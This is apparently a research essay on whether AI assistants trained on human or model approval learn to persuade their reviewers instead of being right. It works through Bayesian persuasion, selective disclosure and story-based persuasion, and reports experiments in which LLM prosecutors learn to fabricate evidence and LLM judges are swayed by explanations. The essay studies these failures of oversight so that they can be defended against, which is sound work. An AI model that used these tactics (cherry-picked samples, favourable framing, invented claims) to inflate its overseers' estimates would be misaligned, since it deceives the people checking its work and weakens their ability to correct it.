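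For plan C, the disagreement is about where the pressure on the displayed material comes from. An assistant that cared about correct answers would not hunt for arguments that fool the reviewer, and that would be a real improvement. But if the reviewer's approval decided what training kept, any habit of argument that had fooled the reviewer would still tend to survive. Turner himself distinguishes grading an agent during training from building an agent that wants good grades, and premise 4 requires only the grading. Shah's objection therefore seems more important here, though his point about "good enough" evaluators is only partly reassuring, since a reviewer who can resist this year's assistant may still be fooled by a later one.

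### Whether the overseer would object to being persuaded

The reviewer might mark plan C down for the persuasion itself, as the honest friend in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* would disapprove of a plan to deceive them.

Suppose the reviewer recognises the persuasion in C with probability d and, if they do, gives the plan 1 instead of 8. C's expected estimate is then 8 − 7d, which falls below A's 6 once d is above 2/7, or about 29%. So a modest success rate is enough, provided it holds for the version of C that the reviewer actually faces. If the assistant can produce many versions, selection removes those that the reviewer recognises and keeps the rest, so a reviewer who catches half of all ordinary attempts may catch almost none of those that survive selection.

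A definition of manipulation that a developer could build into the system would help. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Steven Byrnes looks for one and doubts that a useful one exists. People seem to think someone has been manipulated when their action traces back to another person's free will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people treat Bob as the real author of the act. Byrnes thinks this depends on an idea of free will as a cause that has no cause itself, which does not match how brains work. The better an AI can predict a person, the less sense it can make of the distinction. People also tend to call an interaction counsel if they like it and manipulation if they don't.

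Byrnes considers several substitutes. One, which Max Harms proposed as a stopgap, is to compare what a person wants after dealing with the AI with what they would have wanted if it had done nothing, and to penalise any difference. Byrnes objects that plain true facts can change what people want, though he later allowed that he might have overstated the problem. Another substitute is to check whether the AI moves the person towards or away from what they would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions. It is unclear whether such reflection has a definite result, and Byrnes has no idea how to train an AI of the kind he studies to care about it.

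A more attractive test is whether the AI is trying to bring about a particular opinion. An AI could pass by supplying relevant information and being indifferent to what people make of it. Byrnes likes much about this test but rejects it, because nobody can explain something new and difficult without caring whether the listener understands. An honest assistant following plan A also wants the reviewer to believe the right answer and may rewrite its argument several times, so its effort to convince does not distinguish it from an assistant following C.

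The remaining possibility is to let people judge which interactions are good. Byrnes specifies that they should judge beforehand, since a brainwashed person would be happy about the brainwashing afterwards. A fixed standpoint meets this requirement. He worries that people's judgment and culture can shift gradually, and that an AI with strong goals of its own might shift them.

Several people replied to Byrnes that there are clear cases. One described deception without mentioning free will. In that description, an AI passes on falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give a person false beliefs, and the person then acts on those beliefs in a way that suits the AI. This fits plan C quite well, because the twenty samples are genuine but predictably lead the reviewer to overestimate the plan.

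Byrnes is mainly concerned with changes in what people want, where it may be unclear what would count as a mistake. The difficulty for plan C is slightly different, because there is a ground truth about how often an assistant is right. Embedded persuasion can therefore be defined reasonably clearly as persuasion that raises the reviewer's estimate of the assistant's quality without raising the quality itself. But to apply that definition, the reviewer must already know the quality they are trying to estimate.

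Demski, replying to the same essay, suggests asking which changes of opinion are legitimate. A chess novice who cannot predict a grandmaster's next move would still copy it. Similarly, people often trust their future opinions over their present ones, but not opinions they will form when drunk or after being systematically misled. Many people refuse heroin even though they expect they would enjoy it and want more. A reviewer can likewise say in advance that they would trust the opinion they formed after three hours with the passage, but not the one they formed after a sales pitch. Demski does not claim to know what makes a process legitimate and expects the answer to be as complicated as human values. Still, the reviewer can apply this test without recognising the trick in any particular argument, because they are judging the process that produced their opinion.

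### Three meanings of a fixed standpoint

Whether the argument succeeds depends on what exactly the overseer keeps fixed.

The phrase can mean *the same person at one time*, so that today's reviewer reads the proposal and scores it with today's beliefs and values. Persuasion still works under this reading, because V stays the same but the reviewer applies it to whatever they have just read, and plan C gets its 8. "At one time" is also not quite accurate, because reading takes time. Armstrong's siren world draws its inspector in gradually, and each discovery seems to teach them something about their own values, so the person who finally approves is not quite the same as the one who began.

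It can also mean *a prior that is not conditioned on the message*. The overseer evaluates the policy as an updateless agent would, using the beliefs they held before the assistant told them anything. The argument does not defeat this reading, because persuasion cannot affect a number that does not depend on the message. But the formula in *Policy Alignment* takes the robot's rule as given, and a real overseer has to find out what the rule is. Before hearing anything, the reviewer might think that an assistant from this developer is worth 5 on average. That figure is the same for A and for C. To tell them apart, the reviewer needs information about the policy, and if that information comes from the assistant's own description, the evaluation depends on the message again.

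One commenter under Byrnes's essay describes a proposal, which they attribute to the Alignment Research Center, a research group, that tries to get around this by consulting people who never received the message. For each action it could take, the AI considers the future versions of the person that would result. It takes an action only if all those versions, across all the actions, approve of it on the whole. Suppose the AI could show the person an overwhelmingly persuasive advertisement for paperclips. The version who sees it will be delighted with a world full of paperclips. Most of the others never see it, and when they ask what happens in the world where it was shown, an honest AI tells them. They dislike the answer, so the AI doesn't show the advertisement. This handles persuasion that works only on people exposed to it. But it relies heavily on the AI's honest answers, which are now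 the material shown to the judges, and the commenter expected the scheme to fail for very superintelligent minds if it only ever deferred to future humans.

Finally, the standpoint can be *a rule committed to in advance*, where the reviewer decides how each kind of material will affect the score before seeing any proposal. Suppose they believe that a fraction p of proposals that look as good as C's are worth 8, and that the rest are worth 2. Such a proposal is worth 8p + 2(1 − p) on average, which is more than A's 6 only if p is above two-thirds. A reviewer who thinks p is 0.6 can commit to scoring every such proposal at 5.6, and will then choose A however moving the twenty samples are.

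The argument holds against some rules of this kind but not others. For example, committing early to the rule "Give 8 to anything that reads like an 8" achieves nothing. A rule is useful to the extent that its author foresaw how the material would be produced, including how the assistant would choose its samples. If the assistant changes its methods once it knows the rule, p can fall below the value the reviewer assumed. How much a judge can recover by knowing the assistant's selection rule is a separate problem with its own theory.

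### Whether a judge that never updates is an easier target

Keeping V fixed also means that an argument that fools it today will still fool it next year, so a system seeking V's approval can reuse that argument any number of times.

Suppose the assistant stumbles on a new trick once in every thousand outputs, on average, and then uses it every time. If the reviewer never updates, the trick ends up in nearly all of the assistant's work. Now suppose someone checks one output in a hundred against the ground truth, and the reviewer stops falling for a trick as soon as a check exposes it. A trick then lasts for about a hundred outputs, and the assistant needs about a thousand more to find another, so tricks appear in roughly 100 of every 1,100 outputs, or 9%. That share is much smaller, though it would be higher if the reviewer drew the wrong lesson from a check or if a better assistant found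 tricks faster.

If a judge can learn, the system can also alter the judge, which a fixed standpoint was supposed to prevent. Learning and resisting the system's influence conflict less than they seem to, because the judge can choose what to learn from. In the example, the reviewer changes their mind only after someone else has run checks, and the assistant has no influence over which outputs that person checks.

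Even with a fixed prior, an updateless policy can respond to what happens. An overseer can commit today to a rule for how next year's checks will affect next year's scores. The overseer's values and the rule stay the same, but their opinion of arguments full of statistics can fall sharply. If the rule also counts the assistant's own reports of its successes as evidence, the assistant can shape what the overseer learns, and the overseer may come to trust plan C more with every report.

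## Selective evidence and the value of knowing how it was selected

Suppose a good product passes any test 90% of the time and a poor one 50% of the time. A seller tests a product ten times and shows a buyer three passes. Taken at face value, three passes are (0.9 / 0.5)³ ≈ 5.8 times as likely from a good product as from a poor one. A buyer who started at even odds would be 85% sure the product is good.

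Now suppose the buyer sees the same three genuine passes but knows that the seller ran ten tests and shows three passes whenever there are three to show. The buyer has learned only that the product passed at least three of the ten tests. A good product almost always does that, and a poor one does it 94.5% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.06 to 1 and the buyer should be 51% sure that the product is good.

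Other selection rules give other answers:

| How the seller chose what to show | What three passes are worth |
|---|---|
| Picked three of the ten tests at random, and all three were passes | 5.8 to 1 in favour of a good product |
| Shows three passes whenever there are at least three | 1.06 to 1 in favour of a good product |
| Shows every pass there was | About 13,400 to 1 in favour of a poor product |

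In the last row, the product failed seven tests out of ten, which a good product almost never does.

A buyer may not know how many tests there were. If three and ten seem equally likely, and the seller would show three passes in either case, the ratio is about 1.6 to 1, so merely suspecting hidden tests removes most of the force of the evidence.

The selection rule is part of the seller's policy, so judging the policy helps here. Plan C came with twenty sample arguments, all from passages where the assistant was right. An assistant that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time can both collect twenty such samples from a few dozen passages, so a reviewer who knows how the assistant chose the samples should give them almost no weight. Plan C's score of 8 would then fall back towards the 5 that the reviewer would have given an unknown assistant. The displayed material D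 is unchanged, but the reviewer can now estimate quality from it more accurately.

### Knowing an investigation and choosing one

Knowing the selection rule stops a reader from overrating the evidence, but it doesn't make the evidence useful. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) give an example in which a judge knows exactly how a prosecutor produced the evidence, reasons perfectly, and gains nothing from it.

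The prosecutor wants convictions. The judge wants correct verdicts and so convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs the investigation by deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. The law requires the prosecutor to report the outcome honestly, whatever it is.

With no investigation, the judge acquits everybody. With one that always reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30%. The prosecutor can do better than either by designing an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three out of seven innocent ones. For 100 defendants, the results look like this:

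| | Points to guilt | Points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

When the report points to guilt, the judge is exactly 50% sure. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an undecided judge does what the prosecutor wants, though a very slightly more accurate investigation would make the assumption unnecessary. The judge therefore convicts 60 people, half of them innocent, even though the judge knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

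Rational updating requires only that the judge's beliefs average out to the starting figure, and they do: 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. The prosecutor can spread the beliefs in any way that keeps this average. To get the most convictions, the prosecutor should leave the judge exactly 50% sure of guilt in every conviction and certain of innocence in every acquittal. More than 50% would be wasted, since 50% is enough to convict, and any chance of guilt left in the acquittals could have been used to support another conviction.

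The judge reaches the right verdict for the 30 guilty defendants and 40 of the innocent ones, which is 70% of the time. Acquitting everybody would also have been right 70% of the time. The investigation changed 60 verdicts without improving the judge's accuracy.

A judge who could choose among investigations in advance would demand the fully informative one and always be right. The judge could instead promise to convict only when guilt is at least 90% likely. The prosecutor still prefers some convictions to none, and would now do best with an investigation that points to all 30 guilty defendants and only about three innocent ones. The judge would then be right about 97% of the time. This works only if the promise is binding, because a judge who is 60% sure of guilt would rather convict than acquit. A prosecutor who expected the judge to break the promise would go back to the less informative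 investigation.

An overseer can know a policy without having any influence over it. Policy-level approval can give them both if they can compare several policies or refuse until they are offered a better one. An overseer who can only accept or refuse the prosecutor's original investigation is right 70% of the time, whichever they choose. An AI system that chooses which tests its overseer will see is in much the same position as the prosecutor, even if it reports every result.

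Kamenica and Gentzkow point to institutions that enforce honest reporting. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. The major medical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers entered it in a public registry before enrolling anyone. Such a registry would stop the seller from hiding seven test results, but a company could still register a test that poor products usually pass.

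Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the 60% figure still holds if the prosecutor may conceal some or all of the findings, provided that the judge knows the design of the investigation and can verify whatever the prosecutor reveals. They also show that no other way of communicating would get the prosecutor more convictions. That limit applies only if the judge reasons correctly, and a judge who took every report at face value could convict even more often.

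### When silence counts against the speaker

A judge who can verify what a speaker shows can also learn from what is missing. Suppose products have qualities from 1 to 5, all equally common, and each seller knows and can prove their own product's quality. If buyers treated silence as neutral, they would assume an average quality of 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would show their proof. Silence would now mean 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so sellers with a 3 would come forward too. This continues until only sellers with a 1 have no reason to speak, and buyers can infer the quality of every product.

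When buyers know that a seller has information, they expect anything the seller withholds to be unfavourable, so nobody has to force the seller to disclose it. Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman described it in 1981, and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same conclusion.

In 1985 Dye dropped that last assumption. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2015 working paper, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2017) gives a simple version of Dye's model. A professor is negotiating a salary, and the dean wants to pay what the professor is worth. Half of professors have no evidence of their worth, and are worth 60 on average. A quarter can prove good news, such as an accepted paper, and are worth 90. The other quarter have bad news and are worth 30.

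Professors with good news show it and get 90. Those with bad news say nothing, and the dean can't tell them from professors who have nothing to show. The silent professors are worth (50 × 60 + 25 × 30) / 75 = 50 on average, so the dean pays them 50. Silence still lowers a professor's pay, but by less than showing bad news would. Professors with bad news gain 20, at the expense of those with no news, who lose 10.

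Silence protects the professor more when more people have an honest reason for it. If everybody had evidence, good or bad, silence would give the professor away, and the professor would get only 30. If 90% had no evidence and the rest were split equally between good and bad, the silent professor would get about 58. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes the same effect when a seller's findings are occasionally inconclusive. A seller who knows that a product is poor can keep quiet, and buyers will think it slightly better than it is.

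An assistant that reports no weaknesses may have found some and hidden them, or it may never have looked. If the overseer keeps a log of which tests the assistant ran, the assistant can't pretend it never ran them, and a missing result is again grounds for suspicion. A log is less useful when the assistant makes a short argument about a long passage. It has to leave out nearly all of the passage, so a missing quotation is weak evidence that it was hiding something.

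### When committing to a rule gains nothing

Unlike the judge in the prosecutor example, the dean would not benefit from a binding promise. Suppose the dean announces salaries in advance for good news, bad news and silence. Professors will disclose bad news only if it pays at least as much as silence. But professors with bad news are worth 30 and those with no evidence are worth 60, so paying more for bad news than for silence would move at least one of the two salaries further from the right amount. The best the dean can do is pay both groups 50, which is what would have happened without any announcement.

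Hart and colleagues prove a general version. An agent has some evidence and decides how much of it to show, and a judge chooses a reward. Under certain conditions, the outcome is the same whether the judge sees the evidence first or commits to a rule in advance:

1. The agent can withhold evidence but cannot fake it.
2. The agent can always show everything it has. If it can pass for someone with less evidence, and that person can pass for someone with less still, the agent can pass for the last one too.
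3. Whatever evidence it has, the agent wants the highest reward it can get.
4. For any belief the judge may hold, there is one best reward, and the judge does steadily worse as the reward moves away from it in either direction. The judge's payoff also has to vary smoothly with the reward.
5. The truth has a slight edge. An agent that would get the same reward either way shows everything, and a judge who sees evidence that they did not expect anyone to show assumes that it is all the agent has.

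The judge also needs to know how common each kind of agent is and to draw the correct conclusion from what the agent shows. Hart and colleagues assume the first condition and give counterexamples to the result when any of the others fails.

In one of these, half the professors have no evidence and are worth 60, and the other half have bad news and are worth 30. This time, those with bad news want a salary close to 50, because a higher one would bring duties they dislike. Without a commitment, everybody keeps quiet and gets 45. If the dean promises 30 for bad news and 75 for silence, professors with bad news reveal it, because 30 is closer to 50 than 75 is. The dean then pays half the professors the right amount and the others 15 too much, instead of being wrong by 15 about everybody. The promise has to be binding, because a dean who hears nothing knows the professor is worth 60 and would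 rather pay 60 than 75.

In the United States, the right to silence means that judges and juries may not treat a defendant's refusal to provide information as evidence of guilt. This rule in effect commits them in advance to ignore part of the evidence. Hart and colleagues conclude from the theorem that the law should let judges and juries draw inferences from silence, though their model covers only how well the verdict fits the facts and not the other reasons for protecting a defendant.

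The theorem is consistent with the prosecutor example because the two cases differ in when the evidence comes into existence. The professor already has the evidence and only decides whether to show it, while the prosecutor decides what evidence there will be, so the judge's promise can lead to a better investigation.

Overseers often lack the time to look at everything, which breaks the second condition. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, study a speaker who can present only a limited number of facts. They imagine someone who knows how ten people will vote and mentions that three of them support candidate A. In a friendly conversation, the listener would probably take the three as typical. The same statement is weak evidence when the speaker is trying to persuade the listener that A will win, because three supporters are easy to find.

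In another of their examples, five people each have a 50% chance of supporting the speaker's case, and the listener should accept it if at least three do. The speaker can name only two supporters. If the listener accepts the case whenever the speaker names two, they are wrong when there are exactly two supporters, which happens in 10 of the 32 possible combinations, or 31%.

Suppose the five people are Alice, Beth, Christina, Dan and Edward, and the listener is persuaded only by two supporters of the same sex. Among any three supporters, at least two are of the same sex, so a speaker with a good case can always meet this demand. Of the ten combinations with exactly two supporters, only four meet it. The listener's error rate falls to 4 in 32, or 12.5%, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule does better, even one that involves chance. The rule works because it is harder to satisfy with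 a bad case than with a good one, though it seems arbitrary, since Alice and Beth are no better informed than Alice and Dan.

The listener does not need to be bound to this rule. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that when there are finitely many possibilities and the listener can only accept or reject, any optimal rule is credible, meaning that if the speaker expects the listener to follow it and chooses facts suitably, the listener will still be willing to follow it after hearing them. But worse rules can also be credible. A listener who accepts whenever the speaker names any two supporters is right in 16 of the 26 combinations where the speaker has two to name, or 62%, so they have no reason to start rejecting. An overseer might therefore gain from announcing the better rule, even if they don't need to be bound to it.

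A third option for the listener can make commitment valuable again. In Glazer and Rubinstein's counterexample, a case is type 1 with probability 40% and type 2 with probability 60%. The speaker can prove that a case is type 2 or withhold the proof, but has no proof when the case is type 1. The listener chooses action 1, which is right for type 1, action 2, which is right for type 2, or action 3, which is neutral. The right action is worth 1 to the listener, the wrong one −1 and the neutral one 0. The speaker always likes action 1 best and action 3 least.

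The best rule is to answer proof with action 2 and silence with action 3. Speakers with a type 2 case then show their proof, and the listener averages 0.6. But only speakers with a type 1 case then stay silent, so a listener who gets no proof would want to switch to action 1. If speakers with a type 2 case expect that switch, they will stay silent too. Without a binding promise, the listener therefore averages only 0.2.

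These results suggest that when an overseer gives a plain yes or no on genuine evidence that already exists, most of the value comes from knowing how the system selects what it shows, and keeping the rule fixed adds little. This assumes the overseer can work out the right inference on the spot. A reviewer with three minutes probably won't calculate that three passes are worth 1.06 to 1, and may do better with a rule worked out beforehand. If the system also decides which evidence to create, the overseer is in the same position as the judge and can gain from a binding demand.

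### Models trained to win convictions

All of these results assume that the speaker cannot invent evidence. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, studied what happens when language models can invent it. They used 1,221 criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's Central Criminal Court. Each case has a fixed list of evidence, which only the prosecutor sees. A small language model plays the prosecutor and makes three arguments. After each one, a larger model playing the juror replies and gives the probability that it will convict.

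The team trained two prosecutors, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 1,121 of the cases and tested them on the other 100. Apart from a small bonus for using the right format, the reward depended only on how far the juror's probability rose. The instructions told the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented, but the reward did not take into account its honesty or whether the defendant was guilty.

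With a juror who started at 10%, the smaller prosecutor raised the probability by 49 percentage points before training and 86 after, and the larger one raised it by 37 before and 86 after. During training, fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The models also fabricated more in two settings they had not trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

The juror was never trained and started each case at the same 10%, so the prosecutors gained by learning what to show it, not by changing it from one case to the next. The experiment is therefore a fairly direct example of persuasion in the displayed material, although the juror judged single cases and never chose between prosecutors. The juror was also a model, and people might be harder or easier to convince. The same model also counted the fabrications.

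Wei and colleagues use "fabrication" for a claim with no basis in the evidence list and "misrepresentation" for a distorted account of something on the list. Selection differs from both because every item shown is true. A juror with access to the list could catch a fabricated witness by looking for the witness's name, but the buyer could check all three passes, find them genuine, and still know nothing about the other seven tests.

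In a separate analysis of 8,800 exchanges, the tactics most strongly associated with a high final probability included false information, misrepresentation and telling the juror outright what to believe. Logical argument was also associated with it. The reward did not distinguish between these tactics, so training could favour whichever were easiest to find.

The team then tried to reduce the bad tactics by describing the permitted and forbidden ones in the instructions. This helped a little at first, but the benefit faded as training continued. Some models listed the forbidden tactics correctly in their reasoning and then used them anyway.

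Penalties worked better. The team subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each of eleven forbidden tactics that appeared in a case, so three tactics were enough to cancel the largest possible gain, a 0.9 rise in the juror's probability. The penalties reduced the number of forbidden tactics per case by 55% to 57%. When the models first practised on clean examples from a stronger model, the reductions were 72% for the smaller prosecutor and 61% for the larger. The penalised models became much less persuasive than those trained without penalties, and the penalties reduced pressure on the juror more than they reduced distortion of the facts.

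As ordinary training went on, the prosecutors became worse at telling whether a claim was on the evidence list, so some of their fabrications may have been mistakes. The team added training that made them almost perfect at this test, but they still used about as many forbidden tactics per case as before. Being able to recognise a false claim did not stop them from using it while it still earned a reward.

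### True facts arranged for a purpose

A list of true facts can also mislead. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tests this with 160 scenarios in which someone must decide something, such as whether to join an insurance plan. Each scenario contains six facts that the model is to treat as true, three in favour and three against. The model, which is never told to mislead, writes one summary as a neutral helper and another on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as increasing enrolment. The paper compares the two summaries for twelve versions of current and older models.

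The models left out very little. All six facts appeared in 96.8% of the neutral summaries and 92.9% of those with a goal. Order and wording changed more. In pairs of one favourable and one unfavourable fact, the favourable one came first about 11 percentage points more often in the summaries with a goal. Every model also worded the facts more favourably to the institution, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1.

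In one example, a health plan has an annual out-of-pocket maximum of $8,900. The neutral summary stated the figure and called it high, while the summary written to increase enrolment called it "just $8,900". The second summary also described the plan's out-of-network cover, which is limited to listed emergencies, as an "emergency safety net". It added that this restriction keeps premiums low, which none of the six facts supported. So framing and fabrication are not perfectly separate even here, though the framing score did not count the invented claim.

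The effect was strongest in scenarios about the media, workplaces and finance, and close to zero for most models in scenarios about law. Neither larger models nor models that reasoned before answering were consistently more neutral.

Two people compared the summaries in the 25 highest-scoring and 25 lowest-scoring pairs to test whether readers could notice the difference the scores measured. They had all six facts but did not know which summary was written to serve a goal. For each pair, they judged which summary, if either, gave a better impression than the facts justified. They picked the summary with the goal in 56% of their judgments on the high-scoring pairs and 14% on the low-scoring ones.

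The reader of such a summary can't infer anything from omissions, since all six facts are usually there. A reader who knows about the goal can try to discount the wording, but has to guess by how much. The experiment may understate how often models leave things out, because six short facts fit easily into a summary. An assistant arguing from a 5,000-token passage has far more to omit.

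## Persuasive explanations and confident framing

The buyer who saw three passes could allow for the hidden tests because the buyer knew how often good and poor products pass. Explanations often supply that kind of knowledge by describing the evidence to expect from a good product and from a poor one. A reader who relies on the seller for that knowledge has no independent information to correct it with.

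*Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) presents a theory of persuasion through interpretation. A persuader and a reader see the same data, which the persuader can neither hide nor change. The persuader offers a story that assigns a probability to the data in each possible state of the world. The reader already has a default story and replaces it if the new one makes the data at least as probable. The reader then updates correctly, given the story they have kept or adopted.

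### A story chosen after the data

In the main example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded, and an investor wants to know how likely the sixth is to succeed. The investor starts out thinking that every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. By default, the investor assumes, correctly, that all five companies had the same chance of success. The estimate after s successes in n companies is then (s + 1)/(n + 2), so three successes in five companies give 4/7, or 57%.

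The entrepreneur can reply that something changed along the way, so only the later companies count. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the figures for no change and for a change after the second company, and the other figures follow from the same formulas.

| Story | Probability of exactly this record | Estimate for the sixth company |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 1.7% | 57% |
| A change after the first company | 2.5% | 67% |
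| A change after the second | 8.3% | 80% |
| A change after the third | 2.8% | 75% |
| A change after the fourth | 1.7% | 67% |

The record is five times as probable under the false story about the second company as under the truth, so the investor accepts the false story. Checking the record would not help, because it is accurate.

An investor could still discount the story. If they think there was an even chance of some change, equally likely at each of the four points, averaging over all five stories gives 70%, not 80%. If they think the chance of any change was only one in ten, they get 61%. But they must first think of the stories the entrepreneur did not tell and decide how likely each one was. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that readers cannot come up with their own stories and don't allow for the persuader's freedom to choose one after seeing the data. This is a strong assumption,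 but they find that their main results survive in weaker form when readers are more sceptical of biased persuaders. More data may not help either, since a longer record has more places where something might have changed.

A persuader sometimes wants a story other than the one that fits best. In another of their examples, a broker is trying to sell Pat a fund that had high returns last year. Pat thinks that 20% of funds are good, and that 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones have high returns. On these beliefs, 35% of all funds have high returns, and the chance that this one is good is 43%. Pat will invest only if that chance is at least 50%.

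If the broker says that all funds had high returns last year, the story fits the data perfectly, but Pat's belief stays at 20%. If the broker says that only good funds did, the story would make Pat certain, but it gives the data a probability of only 20%, so Pat keeps the default story. The broker does best by saying that all good funds and 18.75% of bad ones had high returns. That story gives the data a probability of 35%, the same as Pat's default, and raises Pat's belief to 0.20/0.35, or 57%.

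No story can raise Pat's belief above the starting belief divided by the probability that the default story gives the data. A reader who already has a good account of the evidence is therefore hard to persuade. A reviewer who has read only a fifth of a passage and meets a surprising quotation is much easier to persuade.

### Fixing the story in advance

An entrepreneur who had to name the point of change before starting any companies would lose most of this advantage. If nothing really changed, a story chosen in advance would lower the investor's estimate as often as it raised it.

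Aina (2024) shows in *Tailored Stories* that fixing stories in advance is not enough if the persuader may offer several. Suppose a reviewer is 60% sure that an assistant is good. Before the reviewer sees the result of one check, the assistant's developer offers two stories. In the first, good assistants pass the check 90% of the time and poor ones pass 50% of the time. In the second, the check penalises subtle answers, so good assistants *fail* 90% of the time and poor ones fail 50% of the time.

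| | If the assistant passes | If the assistant fails |
|---|---|---|
| First story | Result had probability 74%; belief becomes 73% | Result had probability 26%; belief becomes 23% |
| Second story | Result had probability 26%; belief becomes 23% | Result had probability 74%; belief becomes 73% |

A reviewer who adopts whichever story fits better uses the first after a pass and the second after a failure, and ends up 73% sure in both cases. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor could not raise the judge's belief after every result, because the judge's beliefs had to average 30%. The same constraint applies to a reviewer given only one story, so if a pass raises the reviewer's belief, a failure must lower it. Aina's example is a politician who says before an election both that the system is fair and that opponents may rig it.

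Judging the policy helps here because each story can sound sensible after the matching result, and the contradiction shows only when someone reads the developer's responses to both results together. An overseer can also insist on one story for all outcomes. *The perils of a coherent narrative* (Ispano, 2023) considers a further test, in which people accept a story only if it is right about how often each kind of news arrives. A reviewer who knew that assistants pass this check about three-quarters of the time would reject the second story.

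### How people respond to stories

Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested the theory on people playing investors and advisers. Investors saw ten years of a company's successes and failures. They knew that the company had changed its chief executive once and that this had changed its chance of success, but they didn't know when. Advisers gave them an account of when the change happened and how well the company did before and after it. Some advisers gained by making investors too optimistic or too pessimistic.

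The advice shifted investors' beliefs even when they knew that the adviser had no more information than they did. Stories were more persuasive when they fitted the data better. When investors had to choose between an adviser's story and the process that had actually produced the data, 49% chose the adviser's story. Three measures meant to protect investors brought the average investor no closer to the truth. The experiment closely followed the theory's set-up, so it is better evidence that this kind of persuasion works than of how common it is.

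Some direct evidence also suggests that stories are harder to discount than figures. *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) found in experiments that false stories still had a substantial effect on beliefs after being corrected, while false numbers had little or none.

People have a reason to trust a good explanation. In *Explanations*, Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2024) recorded over 6,900 spoken explanations of answers to financial problems and played them to other people. Listeners copied an answer more often when the explanation was detailed and well structured, whether or not the answer was right. Since right answers tended to come with richer explanations, listening improved accuracy on average. Rich explanations are a useful sign of a right answer because people give better explanations of things they understand. They would stop being useful if an assistant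 had learned from approval to explain right and wrong answers in equally rich detail. In an experiment with 589 people, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that deceptive explanations written by AI were already more persuasive than honest ones.

### Judges that are themselves models

Developers increasingly use AI models as judges, and an experimenter can test these judges by holding the answer fixed and changing only the explanation. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, did this with 14 models that read both images and text. Each judge saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, and had to say whether the answer was right. The main set contained 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models report things that are not there. The proposed answer was wrong for 96 of them.

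The answer came alone or with one of three kinds of support: a plain justification, the step-by-step reasoning that a model had produced along with the answer, or an argument built on one of 41 persuasion techniques. The averages across the judges were:

| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
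| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the judges accepted as right, rose from 58% to 70% or 71%. Deliberate persuasion added nothing to the effect of an ordinary justification. Across the 41 techniques, the amount of rhetoric in an argument did not correlate with its effect, so telling an assistant to avoid rhetoric would probably not remove the problem.

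Two controls help to explain the result. Vacuous text, which had the form of an explanation but no content about the question, made the judges slightly stricter. Reasoning borrowed from a different question made all 14 judges much stricter, and the share of right answers they rejected rose by 31 percentage points. Extra text alone therefore does not produce the result. It seems to depend on specific support for the answer being judged, as the theory of stories would also suggest.

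The explanations made the judges more lenient, but not clearly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. On average, a judge accepted 12 or 13 more wrong answers and 9 or 10 more right ones, so overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. A developer who measured only accuracy would have missed most of the change. This leniency is harmful when an assistant that explains competes with one that doesn't, or when the judge has to accept or reject an answer. However, nobody had selected these explanations for how well they persuaded these judges, as training on approval would.

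Two of the newer judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, were exceptions and rejected more wrong answers with explanations than without. But being able to solve a problem did not reliably protect judges from persuasion. On 70 easier questions, the judges answered 93% correctly when asked directly, yet persuasive arguments lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. Telling judges to be conservative helped on average but made one of them slightly worse.

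*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested a cruder form of persuasion by adding persuasive remarks with no mathematical content to wrong solutions of mathematics problems. All 14 judges, models from 2025 or earlier, were susceptible. Scores rose by up to 8%, or about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, though most increases were much smaller and some remarks lowered scores. Using larger judges, comparing solutions side by side and adding warnings to the instructions did not eliminate the effect.

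### Confidence and the record

A confident tone can also raise a reviewer's estimate of an answer, but an overseer who judges many cases can check whether the assistant's confidence is justified. One case isn't enough. Suppose the assistant says it is certain of its answer about open-access journals. Finding out whether that answer is right doesn't settle whether the confidence was justified, since even when 99% confidence is justified, about one answer in a hundred should be wrong.

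Suppose the assistant says "certain" on a hundred questions, and checking against the ground truth shows that it was right on 70. This record reveals overconfidence that no single answer shows, because an assistant whose 99% confidence was justified would make about one mistake in a hundred answers and practically never thirty.

A policy is *calibrated* if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, 90% of those it gives with 90% confidence are right, and so on. A *proper scoring rule* gives a policy the best expected score when it reports the probability it really has of being right. One such rule charges a penalty of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected penalty is

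q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

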